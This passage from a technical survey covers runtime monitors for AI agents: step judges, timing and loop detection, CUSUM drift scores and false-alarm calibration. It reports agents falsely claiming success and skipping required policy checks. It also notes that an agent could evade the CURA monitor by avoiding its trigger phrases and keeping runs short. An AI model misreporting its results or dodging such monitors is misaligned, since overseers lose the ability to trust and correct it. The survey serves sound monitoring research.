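A monitor trained on outcomes learns to predict whether a run will fail, not whether the agent departed from the procedure. If the refund agent skips the policy check but happens to pay the right amount, the benchmark records a success, and the monitor learns to treat the sequence V L R C as safe. If the agent follows every rule but can't solve the customer's problem, the monitor learns to treat a correct procedure as risky.

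Outcome labels also don't show which step was wrong. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 4 of a 20-step run. With a horizon of three, the labels mark steps 17 to 20 as risky and step 4 as safe. With an unlimited horizon, they mark every step as risky, including the three correct steps before the mistake.

A run's outcome doesn't always match the quality of its steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. On τ²-bench, 8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 47% of the steps in failed runs were right.

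Predicting failure doesn't seem to depend much on the order of steps either. Huang and colleagues tested a version that averaged the records of all steps so far, ignoring their order. It did slightly better than the recurrent network on τ²-bench and TerminalBench, and worse on WebArena and SkillsBench. A monitor that can predict failure this well without using the order of steps can't be relied on to detect that a policy check came after the payment.

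Huang and colleagues had to write rules to find broken procedures. They read 94 failed runs of the retail tasks in τ²-bench and wrote five rules, covering order status, replacement items, quantities, available variants and refund destinations. They combined these rules with the automaton and confirmed each violation in the original trace. Of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failures.

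The number of harmful violations is smaller, because the shop's software rejected a forbidden call in 16 of the 21 successful runs. In the other five, the agent broke a rule without any rejection. The five rules also cover much less than the full retail policy, which helps explain why 8% is far below the rates of corrupt success that Cao and colleagues found.

In two runs, the same violation had different consequences. A customer wanted to return some items and exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The shop accepts returns and exchanges only for orders marked as delivered, and either request changes that status. Both agents broke this rule. One requested the return first, which blocked the exchange, and its run failed. The other made the exchange first, had the return rejected and passed.

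Rules can also improve predictions. Huang and colleagues tested the rule that an agent must look something up between any two changes. On τ²-bench, 35% of failed runs broke this rule, compared with 6% of successful ones. Adding the rule to the automaton improved the ranking of risky prefixes.

### Asking a language model to judge each step

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges of individual steps in agent runs. The judges labelled each step correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web page that turns out to be unavailable. The runs came from four benchmarks and five agents. Two experts also labelled every run independently and agreed on 89% of steps.

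| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 82% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 39% |

The best judge comes fairly close to the level of agreement between the experts, and newer models probably do better. Weaker judges can score below a simple baseline. On the τ²-bench runs, Qwen3-4B scored 58%, while a judge that called every step correct would score about 66%.

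Fan and colleagues closely examined the mistakes of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B. Both called too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled as correct. Locating the first error was harder for nearly every judge than labelling steps in general. This is partly because the labelling rules count every step that depends on an error as wrong, so a judge can miss the original mistake and still label the later steps correctly. *TripletAD* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, cites a figure of up to 74% for frontier models that locate the failing step in text traces without training.

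A judge seems to catch skipped steps more reliably when it has the written procedure. Without it, the judge has to guess which checks the operator requires. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5, had the procedure and flagged every refund made without an eligibility check. On HINTBench, the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 48% of procedural faults. The comparison isn't exact, since Mohammadi's faults all came from one simple desk.

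The wording of the instruction also affects which errors a judge catches. When Mohammadi showed the same judge every step but asked only whether the reply was sound, it caught all 100 refunds that the agent issued without the check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. When it was told to check each step, it flagged all 50.

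Judges are less reliable at naming a fault than at detecting one. Mohammadi's judge detected 257 of 300 planted faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them. Runs that stopped early were a particular problem because they have no wrong step to point to. In 34 cases, the judge named a step that wasn't in the trace, perhaps the one the agent should have taken next. An operator who sends alerts to different teams by type of fault would need to test separately how well the judge names faults.

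Other experiments gave poorer results. Naagarajan and Streif cite a study by Advani of runs in which agents wrongly reported success. No combination of the five judges and five prompting methods had an AUROC above 0.65 on τ²-bench. Dubey measured a recall of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge on 200 prefixes from each benchmark. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing scores about the same as the share of risky prefixes:

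| Benchmark | Share of risky prefixes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| τ²-bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

On SkillsBench, the judge did no better than guessing. But it was asked whether the run would end in failure within three steps, not whether the latest step was right. Answering that requires predicting when the agent will stop, which PrefixGuard could learn from thousands of runs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro can check a procedure.

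### Cost and consistency

A judge that rereads the whole trace after each of n steps reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total. That is 15 steps for a five-step refund and 1,275 for a 50-step run, although providers can reduce the computation by storing text the model has already processed. PrefixGuard instead updates a fixed-size summary, so its computation per step stays constant, and it makes no calls to a language model during the run.

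Mohammadi's judge read each finished run once, which took about 10 seconds on a workstation. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts tripled the time but brought no measurable improvement, mainly because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. It missed 42 invented promises, 32 of them in all three verdicts.

A judge's verdicts can also change when the model and the prompt stay the same. *AgentLTL* reports that a judge's results varied between reruns even with five calls per question, while the results of its formal rules did not. Mohammadi reran two judges two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The judge that checked each step reached the same decision on 392 of 400 runs, but the one that read only the reply did so on 289. An operator therefore needs to retest a judge on known good and bad runs after each software update, even if the model hasn't changed.

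## How are unusual timing, repetition and slow drift detected?

A monitor can detect unusual timing, repetition and slow drift by comparing measurements from a run with those from earlier sound runs. These measurements can include the gaps between actions, how long each action takes, the hour of day, the number of calls and tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), repeated calls, and the amounts in the calls' arguments. Exact repetition is the easiest to detect. Timing has so far been of little help with agents, and nearly every monitor that Dubey tested missed slow drift away from the task.

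### Why timing is noisy

An agent's speed depends on much besides the soundness of its actions. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The durations varied enormously:

| Activity | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one step | 5.7 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
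| A tool runs | 0.3 seconds | 14 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| The agent waits for a person | 1.4 minutes | 21 minutes | 13.9 hours |

Waiting for people took up 92% of total session time. Calls to a single tool, Claude Code's shell, took anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. The models' writing speed also varied widely for inputs of the same length, which Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to server scheduling and differences between model versions. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten other applications and found that components other than the language model, such as searches and databases, took most of the time in half of them.

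A long gap before a refund could mean that the model spent a long time reasoning, that a server was busy or that the customer was looking for the order number. A monitor can remove some of this noise by timing each tool separately and excluding time spent waiting for people. But many failures don't affect timing. Naagarajan and Streif point out, for example, that an agent that quietly leaves a task unfinished doesn't cause a spike in delay.

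### Timing in process mining

Stertz, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma (2020), in *Temporal Conformance Checking at Runtime based on Time-infused Process Models*, add timing to a process model. Their program uses past cases to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each step's duration and of each gap between steps. A new duration x then gets the score

z = |x − μ| / σ

If z exceeds a threshold, often 3, the program multiplies it by a weight for that step and adds the result to the alignment cost. Suppose the refund agent's policy check usually takes 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A check that takes only 0.2 seconds has a z of 3.6. The server may have sent an error page instead of the policy. The program can also score a step that is still running, which in effect sets a deadline based on past durations.

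When tested on a factory log, the method flagged 27 of 1,373 durations and 47 of 1,334 gaps. Some of these occurred when the raw material was running out and the lighter parts took slightly different times to process. In a loan log, it flagged 43 of 12,650 durations, including a fraud assessment that lasted 21 hours when the average was 74 seconds. No expert was available to judge whether the loan deviations mattered.

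The fraud assessments also show a weakness of the z-score. The standard deviation of their durations was 641 seconds, almost nine times the mean. With a threshold of 3, the program would accept any assessment up to 33 minutes long. It could never flag one for being too short, because a duration of zero is only 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. Agents' delays also include a few extremely long ones, so thresholds based on percentiles would probably suit them better.

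### Timing and volume in agent runs

There is little direct evidence on whether timing reveals an agent's deviations. The closest test is *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which extracted 16 features from the traces of two systems, including delays, token counts and numbers of steps. A model trained only on normal runs classified 96% of runs correctly on one system and 90% on the other. The numbers of steps and tools were among the most useful features, while total duration ranked lower.

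That ranking partly reflects how Pathak and colleagues labelled the runs. They counted a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, so the number of calls was almost part of the definition. By this rule, a refund run that harmlessly looked up the order twice would be anomalous. Dubey also recorded delays but left them out of the recommended version of the monitor because they depend on the machine. Neither study tested the hour of day.

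A run's length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74 on airline tasks and 0.46 on retail tasks. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer than successful ones before giving up, but on retail tasks they stopped slightly sooner. A length limit based on airline runs would therefore not help detect failures in retail runs.

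Token use varies too much for a tight limit. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive of four runs on the same coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, the agent tended to view and edit the same file repeatedly. *TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread in token use when GPT-5.4 repeated each of 48 tasks at least eight times. Amounts of money are more informative if the monitor compares them with a related figure. For example, it can compare a refund with the order total.

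### Repeated calls

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. A program can detect such loops exactly, without training. On CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks require many tool calls, all six models tested failed more often in runs with a loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. A loop is therefore a warning sign, but about half of Gemini's runs with a loop still succeeded.

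Loops become more common when the software summarises an agent's history to save space. Summarising raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop from 29% to 57%. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call from the history, and the share of immediate repeats rose from 3% to 49%. When repeated calls were blocked and the earlier result was returned instead, the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the block.

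Requiring the same result prevents false alarms when an agent retries a failed call and succeeds. But an agent that repeatedly checks whether a payment is still pending will appear to be looping even if it is right to wait. The definition also misses the double refund in V L P R R C if the two refunds return different reference numbers, so catching it requires a rule that limits refunds. The coding platform OpenHands flags an agent only after the same call has returned the same result four times in a row. This tolerates short waits but misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls.

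Loops are harder to detect when the calls or results aren't identical. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, distinguish productive cycles, which make progress, from bad ones, which don't. They tested four methods on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which contained a bad cycle:

| What the program looks for | Precision | Recall |
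|---|---|---|
| One component calling another unusually often | 5% | 44% |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 30% | 88% |
| Similar outputs | 16% | 91% |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 62% | 86% |

Flagging repeated calls alone produced many false alarms because an assistant that compares companies has good reason to call the same tool for each one. Similar outputs were also misleading because two companies' price tables look much alike. Requiring both signs detected 49 cycles, with about 30 false alarms. George and colleagues report results for the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so performance on new runs would probably be lower.

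### The cumulative-sum test

If an agent drifts gradually, every step may stay within its normal limits. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control. For each step t, the monitor first calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which a measurement exceeds its normal mean. It then updates a running sum:

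S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

The monitor subtracts the allowance k at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. Suppose k is 0.5 standard deviations and h is 4. If every step is one standard deviation above the expected value, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 4 at the eighth step. A monitor that looked only for single steps more than three standard deviations high would never raise an alarm. One step at three standard deviations lifts the sum only to 2.5, and five normal steps bring it back to zero. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of normal steps doesn't delay a later alarm.

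The delay depends on the size of the shift:

| Every step is high by | Alarm at step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | Never |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, so a short run may end before the sum reaches the threshold. With a shift of one standard deviation, for example, the sum would reach only 2.5 by the end of a five-step refund.

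CUSUM updates its sum once per step, so pauses between steps don't affect it. Some monitors give evidence less weight as it ages, which makes their alarms depend on the agent's speed. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested a score that rises by 0.15 after each failed action, halves every 150 seconds and triggers an alarm at 0.7. If actions are a second apart, five failures in a row trigger it. If they are a minute apart, the score levels off at about 0.62 even when every action fails, so the alarm never goes off.

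Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs with artificial gaps between actions. The fading score crossed its threshold in every run with no added gap and in none with gaps of 60 seconds or more, while a CUSUM raised the same alarms at every gap length. A monitor also needs to report only when a score crosses its threshold, because the score can stay above it for a long time. In one live run of 32 actions, a similar score stayed above the threshold for 25 actions but crossed it only once.

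### Dubey's monitor

Dubey combined CUSUM with a model that predicts the agent's next step. The monitor works as follows:

1. After each step, a program records 43 numbers. Of these, 32 encode the step's text, four measure the language model's uncertainty about its words, and seven describe the action, its duration, the length of the output and any error.
2. A small neural network predicts the numbers for the next step. Most of its connections are random and fixed, and training on healthy runs adjusts only the output layer.
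3. The monitor measures how far the prediction was off compared with the usual error. It keeps separate cumulative sums for the text, the uncertainty and the action, and uses the largest as the run's score. With a single average over all 43 numbers, a change in the four uncertainty measures could go unnoticed.
4. Other healthy runs determine the alarm threshold, for instance so that about 5% of them exceed it.

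Training takes 1.7 seconds and scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the monitor costs far less than a language-model judge.

In the abstract, Dubey reports that the monitor detected 71% of failures across 2,823 agent runs, at a false-alarm budget of 5% and with an AUROC of 0.87. According to the main text, however, these figures come from a simulator that generated the measurements directly, without a language model. Dubey built the failure patterns into the simulator, so the 71% is not an estimate of how well the monitor would perform on real agents.

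The 2,823 runs give a more mixed picture. They come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 770 of them used real tools. Dubey, the study's only author, planted most of the failures. Detection varied by type of failure and across nine sets of runs:

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100% |
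| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66% to 86% on four of five sets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

Corrupted content is hard to detect because the agent may keep behaving normally. Dubey therefore added measures of the content, such as whether a result was relevant to the query and whether its data were well formed. This raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% and of the other failures from 74% to 79%. But a wrong number that looks plausible still can't be detected without an outside source.

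The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. On 1,002 planted failures, Dubey compared it with a simpler method that scores each step separately. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the start of the failure, and 40 points higher when at least nine did. Real failures may rarely last that long. In AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another research group, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. At a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging runs at random. When nine or more steps followed the error, it detected 51%.

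None of the monitors that looked for surprising steps detected slow drift in the agent's goal. The network predicts each step from the ones before it, so a gradual change can look normal at every point. CUSUM can add up small excesses in surprise, but a gradual change may not produce any. A measure of consistency across the whole run detected slow drift, but only weakly.

### When the model or settings change

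The monitor failed when Dubey moved it to a different model without retraining. After training on healthy runs of Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.53 on Llama 3.1-8B and flagged 75% of healthy runs, even though the tasks and tools were the same. Retraining on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. A change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, may also require new training data. In a trial with 30 runs at a high temperature and no planted failures, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even when its training data came from runs at the same temperature.

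A language-model judge has different weaknesses. In the test where Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures overall, it caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of corrupted tool results. The monitor caught every corrupted result on the same runs. Dubey simulated a system that calls the judge only when the monitor is suspicious. It made 6% as many judge calls as a system that judges every step, but only 43% as many detections.

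### Exact checks and a second attempt

Dubey also tested simple checks that need no training. In these tasks, the agent had to collect figures with its tools and report a total. One check recalculates the total from the tool results, and another tests whether the agent made every call the task requires.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
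| Checks of the total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after examining failures in these runs, so a second test on 120 new runs is fairer. In that test, the check of the total caught 54% of failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.6%. The second check's large gain depends on a list of required calls, which someone has to supply for each task. A third check tests whether a tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with a corrupted result, nearly always within one step.

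The checks then served to repair runs. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with one of several messages:

| Message to the agent | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 16% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check your work again | 36% |
| The error found, with the figures | 36% |
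| The name of the failed check, without figures | 45% |

Only the message naming the failed check still had a statistically significant advantage over a plain second attempt after correction for multiple comparisons. It raised the success rate over all 120 tasks from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so none were spoiled. Providing the figures didn't help further, although 26 of the 55 messages with figures contained the correct total.

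In a smaller trial with 25 planted failures, a second attempt repaired most runs only when the agent's goal had changed (four out of five). It didn't repair loops or repeated tool errors, because the broken tool returned the same result again. The software did cut loops short, stopping the agent after 10 steps instead of 30.

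## Why do these monitors raise false alarms, and what reduces them?

Monitors raise false alarms because acceptable runs vary in ways that the expected-behaviour model doesn't cover. Acceptable runs also usually far outnumber bad ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Using past acceptable runs to set the alarm threshold keeps the false-alarm rate near a chosen level until the agent, its tools or its tasks change. Most ways of reducing false alarms also make the monitor miss more deviations.

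### Base rates

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 10,000 runs. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many of the runs are bad:

| Bad runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 568 | 460 | 55% |
| 100 | 71 | 495 | 13% |
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 1% |

When bad runs are rare, better recall does little to improve precision. With 100 bad runs, perfect recall would raise precision only from 13% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 22%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

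People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies it to computer security, using the example of a small site with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson expected staff to ignore the alarms long before false ones became that common. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

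For agents, the base rate depends on what counts as a bad run. Successful attacks may be very rare, but broken procedures are more common. In Cao and colleagues' tests, at least 27% of each model's successful runs broke a rule or misinformed the customer. If 27% of runs were bad, 84% of the alarms in the example would be correct. The same error rates can therefore be acceptable for finding skipped checks but too high for finding attacks.

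Even a low error rate per step can also lead a monitor to flag many sound runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it flags 5% of sound five-step runs, 26% of sound 30-step runs and 63% of sound 100-step runs. In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain runs, so the real figures are somewhat lower. Running several monitors side by side also increases false alarms. Five independent monitors that each flag 5% of sound runs would together flag 23%.

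### Where false alarms come from

Many tasks have more than one valid solution. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on an agent that operates a desktop computer. In one task, the agent had to brighten a picture on a slide and save the result. The benchmark accepted any brighter version that preserved the picture's structure, whether the agent used the menus or wrote a short program. A monitor that had learned only from runs that used the menus would flag the program, even though the result is just as good.

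Monitors can also mistake legitimate repetitive work for a fault. Kumar and colleagues tested a loop-detection rule that flagged a run if the same sequence of three actions occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and few of the latest actions were new. The rule agreed with a manual review on 12 of 15 long runs, but it also flagged legitimate work such as formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. They concluded that a reliable loop detector needs a measure of progress, such as whether a file has changed.

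Legitimate steps can be new to the monitor because they are rare. Cho and colleagues calculated how many past runs an automaton needs before it has probably seen every normal transition. For their SWE-agent data, which have 51 transitions, about 693 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing every transition that occurs in at least 1% of runs. A transition that occurs in only one run in 1,000 has a 50% chance of being absent from those 693 runs. If it is absent, it will cause about ten false alarms in the next 10,000 runs. Changes to products and policies also introduce new legitimate steps. If a shop starts offering store credit, every run that uses it will look unusual at first.

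The mapping from raw actions to activities can be too fine or too coarse. Kumar and colleagues round the position of each mouse click to a 50-pixel grid when they test whether an agent is repeating itself. Without rounding, two clicks on the same button would usually count as different actions, but rounding can also make clicks on two small neighbouring cells count as the same action, so an agent working down a column may appear to be stuck. Their list of phrases that suggest trouble is also broad enough to include "instead of" and "alternative". At least one phrase from the list appeared in 45% of successful runs, compared with 83% of failed runs.

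Coarse labels can reduce false alarms by hiding differences between actions. At one level of detail, Cho and colleagues' automaton for airline customer service has only five activities, such as the agent calling a tool or the user replying. It accepts nearly every sound run, but it doesn't distinguish a refund from a policy check.

A monitor can raise a false alarm because its rule is wrong. A shop may have withdrawn a rule that the monitor still enforces, or a language model may have dropped a condition when it extracted the rule from a prompt. The labels used for scoring can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues found broken rules in some runs that a benchmark counted as successes. A monitor that flagged only those runs would have a measured false-alarm rate of 8%, even though every alarm would be correct under the shop's policy.

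### An older critique of anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was rarely used in practice despite its popularity in network security research. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble earlier examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Errors also have serious consequences, network traffic varies enormously, and good test data are scarce. Finally, an alarm shows that something is unusual but not what it means for the site, a problem they called the semantic gap.

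The semantic gap exists for agents. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from their monitor's signals whether a better plan could fix a failing run, but their predictions were close to chance (AUROC 0.44 to 0.59). The monitor could often detect that a run was going wrong but not why. Written rules and trace alignment have less of this problem because each alarm shows which rule was broken or which step was skipped.

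The objection about variety applies only partly to AI agents. Their tool calls are far more regular than network traffic, as the small size of Cho and colleagues' automata suggests. The text, timing and arguments of those calls vary much more, so the objection applies more to monitors that measure them.

Test data are easier to get than they were for networks, since developers can run an agent thousands of times on tasks with a known answer. But researchers still plant many of the faults themselves, and planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. The harm an error does depends on the response, so a false alarm that wakes an engineer is much worse than one that makes the agent repeat a lookup.

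### Moving a monitor to another model

Two results seem to conflict. One of Cho and colleagues' automata could follow every step in the customer-service runs of four language models. Dubey's statistical monitor did no better than chance when it was moved from Qwen to Llama, even though the tasks and tools stayed the same.

Part of the explanation is that the automaton had learned from all four models. When Cho and colleagues built an automaton from one model's runs and tested it on another's, it could follow 96% of the steps on airline tasks, 97% on retail tasks and 99% on telecom tasks. Even at these rates, a monitor that raised an alarm at every step the automaton could not follow could flag many sound runs. If those steps were spread evenly across the airline tasks, about half of all 20-step runs would contain at least one.

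The monitors also measure different things. The tools and tasks, which stayed the same, largely determine which tool calls can follow each other. The model has more influence on how often the agent takes each path. Cho and colleagues' failure predictor relies partly on such frequencies, and its average AUROC fell from 0.88 on the model it was trained on to 0.79 on others. Most of Dubey's measurements describe the wording of the agent's output, which differs even more between models.

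| Monitor | Change | AUROC before or after retraining | AUROC after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues' failure predictor | Another language model | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Kumar and colleagues' monitor | A stronger model as planner | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Dubey's monitor | From Qwen to Llama | 0.89 | 0.53 |

These figures show whether the scores still rank bad runs above healthy ones, whatever the threshold. In Dubey's case they no longer did, so a new threshold couldn't have helped, and the monitor had to learn from healthy Llama runs. In Kumar and colleagues' case the ranking partly held, but the false-alarm rate tripled with the old threshold. A new threshold would fix the false alarms there, but not the weaker ranking.

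Allowed sequences therefore seem to carry over between models better than scores do, and scores better than thresholds. The evidence for this ranking comes from only a few systems, and the only test of how well sequences carry over used customer-service tasks.

### Split-conformal calibration

An operator can choose the threshold so that it limits false alarms over a whole run. Huang and colleagues use a method called split-conformal calibration for PrefixGuard, their monitor that predicts failure. It needs a set of sound runs that played no part in training the monitor:

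1. Score every step of each run and keep only the run's highest score.
2. Sort these highest scores from lowest to highest.
3. For n runs and a false-alarm limit α, calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Set the threshold just above the kth score.

With 99 sound runs and a limit of 10%, k is 90, so the threshold lies just above the 90th-lowest score. If a new sound run is like the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands above the 90th old score is at most 10%. Because the method uses each run's highest score, this limit covers the whole run, however many steps it has.

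The limit holds on average over many calibration sets, so the rate with any one set can be higher. In PrefixGuard's tests, which set the limit at 10%, the average false-alarm rate ranged from 7% to 13% depending on the benchmark and the warning horizon. On τ²-bench, it exceeded the limit at all six horizons. This isn't strong evidence that the method failed, because every test on τ²-bench used the same data split, and an unlucky split would affect them all.

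### CURA and Learn-then-Test calibration

Kumar and colleagues wanted a firmer limit. Their monitor, CURA, watches an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, but it also claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, so its own reports were little help in finding the failures.

After each step, CURA updates six measurements:

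- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, text length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
- how far the new screen differs from a prediction based on successful runs
- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how the agent's time is spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

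CURA expresses each measurement in standard deviations from its normal value and combines them into one score per step. It then keeps a cumulative sum of the excesses. CURA does not call a language model.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using a method called Learn-then-Test. They divide the successful runs into two groups and use one to learn what normal runs look like. They then try thresholds on the other group, from the strictest to the most lenient. A threshold passes if it raises so few false alarms that the count would be unlikely if the true rate were above the limit. They stop at the first threshold that fails and use the one before it. This procedure gives a 95% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the true false-alarm rate within the limit.

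This assurance requires a safety margin. With 100 sound runs and a limit of 10%, Learn-then-Test accepts a threshold only if it flags at most four of them, whereas split-conformal calibration allows nine. It also needs more data. These are the smallest numbers of sound runs with which each method can set a threshold at all:

| False-alarm limit | Split-conformal | Learn-then-Test, 95% confidence |
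|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With so few runs, the threshold must be above every score in the calibration set, so the monitor will miss many bad runs. When failures are rare, an operator needs a very low false-alarm rate, which requires many sound runs.

CURA's results show how many failures a stricter limit misses:

| False-alarm limit | False alarms | Failures detected | Median steps left at the alarm | False alarms on new runs | Failures detected, new threshold each time |
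|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 | 14.0% | 56% |

The last two columns are averages over 200 repetitions. In each repetition, Kumar and colleagues relearned normal behaviour, set a new threshold and measured false alarms on successful runs they had held back. The false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in 2% to 6.5% of repetitions, close to the 5% the method allows.

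At the 10% limit, CURA flagged 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so 61% of its alarms were correct. That share depends on how often runs fail, and here about a fifth did. If only 5% had failed, about 25% of alarms would have been correct, and if 1% had failed, about 6%.

A much simpler monitor that only counts tokens detected 34% of failures at the 10% limit and 38% at the 20% limit. CURA's extra measurements therefore help, but failing runs tend to be longer, which explains much of its success. CURA detected 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, and none of the five in the word processor and the media player. The failures it missed were mostly short runs that looked normal and ended with a confident but wrong claim.

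### What a calibration guarantee covers

Both methods limit how often the monitor flags sound runs, but neither guarantees that it will detect any particular share of bad ones. An agent that deliberately hid its failures could avoid CURA's phrases and keep its runs short. Recall would then fall towards zero, even though the limit on false alarms still held.

The limit on false alarms also applies to the whole mix of tasks, so the rate for one type can exceed it. At CURA's 10% limit, the monitor flagged 7 of 65 successful runs on tasks with several applications (11%) and none of the 41 successful runs in the image editor and the operating system. If users requested more tasks with several applications, the overall false-alarm rate would rise even with the same agent and monitor.

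Split-conformal calibration depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and future sound runs could be swapped without changing their probabilities. Learn-then-Test requires future sound runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new model, a new tool or a seasonal change in customers' requests can break these assumptions. So can using the same runs to build a monitor and to set its threshold. Huang and colleagues used the same runs to estimate the risk of each state in PrefixGuard's automaton and to set the automaton's threshold, so they treat that threshold as a practical setting without a guarantee.

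Both PrefixGuard and CURA treat successful runs as sound when they are calibrated, but some successful runs skip required steps. If 27% of successful runs break the procedure, a monitor limited to flagging 10% of successful runs can catch at most 37% of those violations, however good its scores are. An operator can avoid this limit by calibrating only on successful runs that follow the written rules.

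### Separate baselines for each goal

Whether an action is suspicious can depend on the agent's goal. A shop's agent may export the customer list for a monthly report, but it has no reason to do so during a refund. If the monitor learns one baseline from all runs, it may flag the export for a monthly report because those reports are rare, and miss an export during a refund.

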